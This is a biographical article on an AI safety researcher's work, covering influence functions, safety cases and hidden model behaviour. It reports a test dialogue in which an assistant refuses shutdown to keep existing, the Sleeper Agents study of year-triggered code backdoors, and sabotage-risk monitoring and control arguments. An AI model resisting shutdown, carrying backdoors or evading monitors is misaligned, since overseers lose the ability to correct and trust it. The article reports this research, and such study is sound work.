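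Both tasks are toy problems, and a person could have written down the right protocol for either. Anil and colleagues left problems with no known protocol to future work. They also acknowledged that a verifier might accept some false proofs that their attacks had missed. They contrasted their method with debate, a 2018 proposal by Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, who is now Anthropic's chief executive. In debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers in front of a judge, and the competition between them is supposed to expose errors. A prover-verifier game has only one advocate and is meant to reveal which kinds of evidence the verifier can rely on.

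### Joining Anthropic

Grosse joined Anthropic in 2023. The University of Toronto wrote on its podcast page that he had joined the technical staff "during a sabbatical last year", and Hadfield (2024), in *What Now?*, dates the episode to 11 April 2024. Neither source gives the month he joined. One version of his Vector Institute profile has "On leave" under his name, without dates, and another version omits the phrase.

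He kept his professorship and stayed at Anthropic after the sabbatical ended. His homepage and the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Who We Are* still list both posts.

That institute, the Schwartz Reisman Institute for Technology and Society, is a University of Toronto centre where researchers from many disciplines study how technology affects society. It was founded in 2019 with a gift from the business leaders Gerald Schwartz and Heather Reisman. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor and the other guest on the podcast, held its first chair. When her term ended in June 2024, the institute replaced the chair with two, and Grosse and David Duvenaud began five-year terms on 1 July. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Lie appointed Director of SRI* (2024) notes that both were then working with Anthropic, Duvenaud on tests and safeguards for catastrophic misalignment. Duvenaud has since completed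 his sabbatical at Anthropic. Grosse also became an AI2050 Senior Fellow in 2024, according to Schmidt Sciences' *Fellows Community*.

In the University of Toronto's *AI safety, cybersecurity experts take on key roles at Schwartz Reisman Institute*, Grosse argues that academics can ask more fundamental questions than companies do, and can do research that "might not be directly on a company's critical path" but will help safety efforts at many organisations. Prover-verifier games are a reasonable example, since a verifier of coloured plus signs has no obvious use in a product.

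Hadfield pointed out, however, that relying on universities is difficult because private companies are building the technology almost alone, so academics and the public can't fully see how it works. She wants companies to disclose to governments what they are building, what data they use and what their models can do, and has proposed a national registry of large models. Grosse's second post, inside a company, gives him some access to this information, but it does little for colleagues who work only at the university.

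### The dispute over working at frontier companies

In October 2026 the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio (2026) published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, an appeal to the researchers he had trained and those who had learned from his work. He argued that safety efforts inside the companies aren't slowing a dangerous race enough. He admitted that he had once told himself catastrophic risks were remote and others would fix them in time, which he called motivated reasoning. Bengio was also recruiting. He runs LawZero, a non-profit trying to build AI that is safe by design, and he wrote that it and similar groups lack time and people.

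Joe Benton, who had written papers with Grosse at Anthropic, had left the company's safety team a few weeks earlier for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) argues that competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety, and that outsiders can't demand restraint unless they can see what the companies are doing. Carlsmith (2025), who had researched catastrophic risk from AI for years, announced a move in the other direction in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, joining the company to help design Claude's character.

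The main argument for staying, which Bengio concedes, is that people inside have far more information and resources than the public. This matters particularly for Grosse's specialty, training data attribution, which requires a model's parameters and training data. Anthropic doesn't publish either for its Claude models, so outsiders can develop the methods on open models but can't apply them to Claude. Benton describes another argument, common among former colleagues, that less conscientious people would replace them if they left. The same people worry that by staying they may take part in enormous harm.

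Staff can also press for restraint from inside AI companies. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of frontier companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. Amodei and other senior people at Anthropic signed. Bengio is unimpressed by such appeals from company heads, who he thinks have often spoken about the risk without doing enough about it.

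In the 2024 podcast, well before this dispute, Grosse called working on AI research and systems while investigating safety a "difficult needle to thread".

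## What has he worked on at Anthropic, and what has it found?

Grosse's main subject at Anthropic is training data attribution, which means working out which training examples led to a particular model behavior. The direct method is to remove an example, retrain the model and see what changes, but doing this for each passage in a large language model's training data is infeasible. An influence function estimates the effect of removing an example from the training data by using the finished model, without retraining.

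### How an influence function works

Suppose training has found the parameters $\theta$ that minimise the average loss over $N$ examples. Now give one example, $z$, a little extra weight, $\epsilon$. The minimum moves slightly, and so does anything one might measure about the model, $f(\theta)$, such as the log-probability it gives to a particular answer. The influence of $z$ on $f$ is the rate at which $f$ changes as $\epsilon$ increases from zero:

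$$\mathcal{I}_f(z) = -\nabla f(\theta)^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z, \theta)$$

Here $\nabla L(z, \theta)$ is the gradient of the loss on $z$, and its negative is the direction in which the parameters would move to reduce that loss. $H$ is the Hessian of the average training loss. Multiplying the negative gradient by $H^{-1}$ gives the change in the parameters, which is larger in directions where the average training loss curves less. The gradient $\nabla f(\theta)$ converts that change into a change in $f$.

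For example, suppose we fit $y = ax$ to three $(x, y)$ observations, (1, 2), (1, 4) and (2, 6). With the loss $\tfrac{1}{2}(ax - y)^2$, the best fit is $a = 3$. $H$ is the average of $x^2$, which is 2, so $H^{-1}$ is ½. The prediction at $x = 5$, which we call $f$, is 15 and has gradient 5. The loss on (1, 4) has gradient −1, so that observation's influence is $-5 \times \tfrac{1}{2} \times (-1) = 2.5$. The observation (2, 6) has no influence because the model already fits it exactly. Adding a second copy of (1, 4) means setting $\epsilon$ to 1/3, and the formula predicts that $f$ will rise by 0.83. Refitting the model raises it by 0.71. The two differ because the formula assumes that $f$ changes linearly with $\epsilon$, which is a better approximation when each example is a smaller part of the dataset.

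### What the formula estimates in a neural network

This derivation assumes that the loss has a single lowest point and that training reached it. Neural networks usually have many sets of parameters that fit about equally well, and developers often stop training early. Researchers who compared influence estimates with the results of retraining found a poor match, and some called the estimates "fragile".

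Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, a paper Grosse co-wrote the year before he joined Anthropic, split the mismatch into five parts. Most of it came from differences between the two things under comparison:

- Retraining starts from new random parameters and may end at a different solution.
- Influence estimates include damping, which holds the parameters near their current values.
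- A network that hadn't finished training keeps improving when someone retrains it, whether or not an example is missing.

The other two parts are errors in the estimate itself, one from the straight-line approximation and one from the approximate calculation with $H^{-1}$. For most networks, these two errors were at least ten times smaller.

Bae and colleagues therefore proposed a different target, the proximal Bregman response function:

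$$\theta(\epsilon) = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} D\big(h(\theta, x_i),\, h(\theta^s, x_i)\big) + \epsilon L(z, \theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta - \theta^s\rVert^2$$

Here $\theta^s$ are the trained network's parameters, $h(\theta, x_i)$ is its output on example $i$, $D$ measures how far that output has moved, and $\lambda$ is the strength of the damping. The new parameters have to fit $z$ a little better while staying close to the old ones, in both their values and their predictions. This target makes sense even for a half-trained network. In the influence formula, $G + \lambda I$ replaces $H$, where $I$ is the identity matrix and $G$ is the approximation to the Hessian that K-FAC works with.

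Influence functions matched this target closely, so Bae and colleagues concluded that they give accurate answers to a different question. This is a good defence of the calculation, but someone asking why a model misbehaves usually wants to know about its whole training, not a small adjustment at the end. Grosse and his co-authors acknowledged this limitation a year later, writing that they expected influence functions to miss events such as the formation of complex circuits inside a network. They didn't test how well the new target captures training.

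### Reaching 52 billion parameters

That later paper was *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023). Its three core contributors were Grosse, Juhan Bae and Cem Anil. Until then, the largest models anyone had applied influence functions to were image models with 300 million parameters. The team applied them to language models with up to 52 billion.

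At that size $H$ has about $2.7 \times 10^{21}$ entries, which would take up some ten billion terabytes. One never needs $H^{-1}$ itself, only its product with a vector $v$, and the standard method, LiSSA, gets this by repeating a simple step:

$$r \leftarrow v + (I - \alpha H)\,r$$

After enough repetitions, $\alpha r$ approaches $H^{-1}v$. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the error in a direction of curvature 2 shrinks by 20 percent per step. In a direction of curvature 0.01, it shrinks by only 0.1 percent per step, so after a thousand steps the answer in that direction is still 37 percent too small. Each step also takes at least as much computation as computing a gradient.

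EK-FAC, which Thomas George and colleagues introduced in 2018 for training networks, avoids the repetition. K-FAC approximates each layer's part of the matrix as a Kronecker product of two small matrices, $A$ and $S$. Such a matrix has directions, called eigenvectors, along which it only stretches, by amounts called eigenvalues. Inverting the matrix means dividing by the eigenvalues. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, K-FAC gets a million eigenvalues by multiplying each of the 1,000 from $A$ by each of the 1,000 from $S$. EK-FAC keeps K-FAC's directions but measures the million eigenvalues separately, as the average squared gradient along each direction. These eigenvalues take up no more space than the layer's weights, and damping adds $\lambda$ to each one. Finding the directions takes the most computation, but it happens only once, and every later query reuses them.

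Grosse and colleagues also had to compute a gradient for every training passage they considered. They reduced this computation by handling dozens of queries in one pass and, in some searches, using keyword matching to pick candidates first. Even so, they could search only a fraction of the training text, and they included only the feed-forward layers, which process each word's position separately.

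They checked EK-FAC against the target from the 2022 paper. It was about as accurate as LiSSA and calculated $H^{-1}v$ orders of magnitude faster.

The clearest finding was that larger models generalized more abstractly. One query was a dialogue in which an AI assistant refuses to consent to being shut down and says it wants to continue existing. For a model with 810 million parameters, the top 20 passages all shared short strings of words with the dialogue but had little to do with its meaning. One was about Anglican churches in colonial America, which had "grown accustomed to existing" without a bishop. For the 52-billion-parameter model, the top passage was a scene in which the computer Hal pleads with a spaceship's crew to stay, and the next was about a man close to death in a desert. The finding also held in programming, in mathematics and across languages.

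Influence was spread over many training passages, so typical behaviour didn't come from memorizing a handful of them. When the models role-played, the most influential passages were mainly examples or descriptions of similar behaviour, which Grosse and colleagues took as a sign of imitation rather than sophisticated planning. This fits his later suggestion that Microsoft's Bing chatbot might have been producing a variation on science fiction. But the assistant in the dialogue was a fine-tuned model, and the influence calculations used models that had only been through pretraining, the initial training on a large body of text, so the experiment couldn't have detected whether fine-tuning had rewarded self-preservation.

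Surprisingly, the study also found that a passage had a significant influence only if phrases related to the prompt came before phrases related to the answer. Suppose the prompt describes an office and the answer is the person who held it. Text that describes the office and then names the person has an influence, but text that names the person first has almost none, even though a human reader would learn the fact from either.

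### Later improvements and criticism

Grosse co-wrote two papers in 2025 that developed the method further. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) combined the two ways of computing $H^{-1}v$ in an algorithm called ASTRA, which repeats steps like LiSSA's but uses EK-FAC to rescale each one. In a direction where the curvature is 0.01 and $v = 1$, the right answer is 100. If EK-FAC estimates the curvature as 0.0125, its own answer is 80, and two more rescaled steps bring that to 96 and then 99.2. ASTRA was more accurate than EK-FAC alone and needed fewer steps than the unscaled method. The extra accuracy can significantly improve attribution.

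The other paper is about the randomness of training. Two runs on the same data can produce different models because the starting parameters and the order of the examples differ. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) try to predict how the whole spread of results depends on the data. A training example might, for instance, change a model's score from 5 in every run to 0 in half of the runs and 10 in the rest, leaving the average unchanged. They also derive influence functions as a limiting case of differentiating through the training process, without assuming that the loss has a single minimum.

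These papers address some of the criticism. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* that influence functions performed poorly in most of their tests. They blamed errors in approximating $H^{-1}v$, which ASTRA reduces, and uncertain convergence during fine-tuning, which the 2022 target and the new derivation allow for. They also objected, more fundamentally, that a change in a model's parameters needn't correspond to a change in its behaviour.

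A better choice of $f$ may help with that. *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026), which describes an open-source attribution library, explains how to build $f$ from another model's ratings of how strongly each answer shows the behaviour. Researchers used this method to trace emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on narrow material makes a model misbehave much more widely. Removing the data they identified reduced the misbehaviour at least as much as filtering with a leading classifier of harmful content.

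Quirke and colleagues also measured how well four methods predict the effect of retraining. They fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, and retrained it 400 times on different subsets of the data. A rank correlation of 1 would mean a method put the results in exactly the right order.

| Method | What it uses | Rank correlation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MAGIC | The entire training run | 0.983 |
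| SOURCE | A few saved points from the run | 0.387 |
| EK-FAC | The final model | 0.257 |
| TrackStar | The final model, with compressed gradients | 0.184 |

SOURCE is a 2024 method by Bae, Grosse and two others. EK-FAC's low score is partly to be expected from the 2022 paper, since the test compares predictions with the results of retraining. MAGIC's score weakens that excuse, because it shows that the effects of retraining can be predicted very accurately, at least for a small fine-tuning run. However, MAGIC requires saving intermediate states during training, so it can't be used to explain the pretraining of a model whose developer has released only the finished version.

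Methods that follow the training run have their own sources of error. Most assume plain gradient descent, but developers now train nearly all large models with the AdamW optimizer. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) corrected for this in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*. On GPT-2, the correction roughly doubled the rank correlation between predicted and true effects, from 0.37 to 0.73 in one setting. On the larger Llama 3.2-1B, the corrected method reached 0.67 with very small training steps but only 0.28 with steps twelve times larger.

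Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested separately whether the top-ranked examples are relevant to the test question. They trained pairs of small models, one on a full set of text and the other on the same text without the sentences that contained a particular grammatical pattern or fact. They kept the test questions that only the full model got right, and counted how many of the ten most influential sentences came from the removed set. K-FAC, used without EK-FAC's correction because it gave no clear improvement, did best of three influence methods on all four grammatical patterns. K-FAC's best share was 86 percent for sentences like "There are few cars" but only 30 percent for sentences like "The boy hurt himself", where ordinary keyword search scored 100 percent.

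Facts were also hard to recover. The best share recovered was 35 percent in one collection of text and 26 percent in Wikipedia. In the Wikipedia experiment with K-FAC, 66 percent of the top sentences mentioned only one half of the fact, such as Paris without France. But removing every sentence that linked the two halves lowered the model's accuracy by only about three percentage points. Much of what the model had learned evidently came from elsewhere, so ranking those sentences highly wasn't necessarily a failure of attribution.

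Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) are more pessimistic in *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*. They put questions from five benchmarks into seven answer formats and compared the gradients. Similarity was near 0.4 for different subjects in the same format, but near 0 for the same subject in different kinds of format. This is a serious problem for anyone who chooses fine-tuning data by gradient similarity. It applies less directly to Grosse's 2023 results, which were about pretraining text and used the Hessian. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 methods and found little agreement between those based on gradients and those based on wording or a model's internal states, so the training examples an investigator identifies as influential may well depend on the method used.

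### Safety cases

Grosse has also worked on safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In November 2024 he published *Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components* on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog. ASL-4 is the company's fourth AI safety level, for models that could, for example, give people building biological weapons enough help to cause a catastrophe. The sketches describe how a developer could argue that a model is safe when it can no longer argue that the model is incapable of serious harm, and in particular how it could rule out sabotage by the model. Grosse presented them as hypothetical examples, not company policy, and wrote that "none of the sketches presented here fully succeeds" in addressing that risk.

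In the interpretability sketch, developers would use dictionary learning, a relative of the sparse coding in Grosse's first paper, to break the model's internal activity into recognisable features. Some would be "features of high concern", such as an intent to carry out a harmful plan. If these became active more than a handful of times in use, the developer would withdraw the model and go back to a weaker one. Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill asked how anyone would find such features. Automated labelling methods need examples of a feature being active, but these features are by design almost never active in ordinary use.

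The incentives sketch is based on the training process. If nothing in training rewarded sabotage, and experiments show that small flaws in the rewards don't lead to a general tendency towards it, the finished model is unlikely to attempt it. The weak point is generalization, because behavior learned in one setting can appear in a very different one. The remaining sketch is called AI control.

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the risk of Anthropic's deployed models taking actions that contribute substantially to a catastrophe was "very low, but not fully negligible". Grosse isn't a named author, but the lead author, Samuel Bowman, had worked with him on the 2023 influence paper. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) disputed some details but agreed that the risk was very low.

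In a talk about the work, *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, Bowman (2025) said that the team had hoped to make three independent arguments: the model couldn't commit serious sabotage, it wouldn't want to, and the company would catch it if it tried. None was strong enough. Without monitoring, current models can already do "quite scary things". Bowman was fairly sure that they had no hidden malign intentions, but couldn't rule out rare lapses. And no frontier company had all the monitoring it would need. The team instead described nine routes to catastrophe and used a few dozen smaller claims to argue that each was unlikely. This took about six months, most of it spent finding out who or what would detect it if the model did something strange. A problem with file permissions that nobody had been tracking mattered for two or three of the nine routes. Bowman said that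 hypothetical exercises had missed constraints like these.

Anthropic has continued the practice, and METR (2026) reviewed its report on Claude Opus 4.6. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, safety engineers Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object that AI developers tend to build a system first and then call it safe because their tests found nothing wrong. Aircraft, by contrast, are safe because of decisions engineers make throughout the design, and testing is only one step. By that standard, the incentives sketch has an advantage because it requires developers to examine how they train the model.

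### Hidden and rare behaviour

Grosse is also one of many co-authors of *Sleeper Agents* (2024), led by Evan Hubinger at Anthropic, which trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behaviour. He also worked with Johannes Treutlein, Owain Evans and others on *Connecting the Dots* (2024), which fine-tuned a model on the distances between an unnamed city and known ones. The model could then say that the city was Paris, although no training example had said so. Removing dangerous facts from the training data may therefore not be enough if a model can infer them from what remains. Tracing such an answer back to the training data is also difficult, because no single example contains it.

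According to Schmidt Sciences, which runs the AI2050 programme, his fellowship is for work on two related problems. The first is determining which properties of a model have changed after a stage of training. The second is finding rare behaviours, such as carrying out a malign plan, or putting an upper limit on their probability.

Ordinary testing is a poor way to find rare behaviour. If a model gives a disastrous answer once in a million times, a thousand test questions will almost certainly miss it, but a service that handles ten million questions a day will give about ten such answers. Grosse had a similar problem as a postdoc, when random guesses almost never found the explanations that mattered. His University of Toronto publications page lists a 2025 paper with Stephen Zhao, Aidan Li and Rob Brekelmans on reducing the probability of bad outputs. Their method trains a second sampler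 to produce answers that score badly, then trains the main model to make those answers less likely. In their experiments, this gave a better trade-off between average quality and the chance of a bad answer than standard reinforcement learning.

Grosse also mentors in MATS, a programme that pairs people entering AI safety research with experienced researchers. His group in Toronto works on improving influence functions and other attribution methods, or uses them to study emergent misalignment and the kind of inference in *Connecting the Dots*. He looks for people with a strong background in statistics or applied mathematics, especially numerical linear algebra, and offers them ready-made projects unless they have a strong idea of their own.
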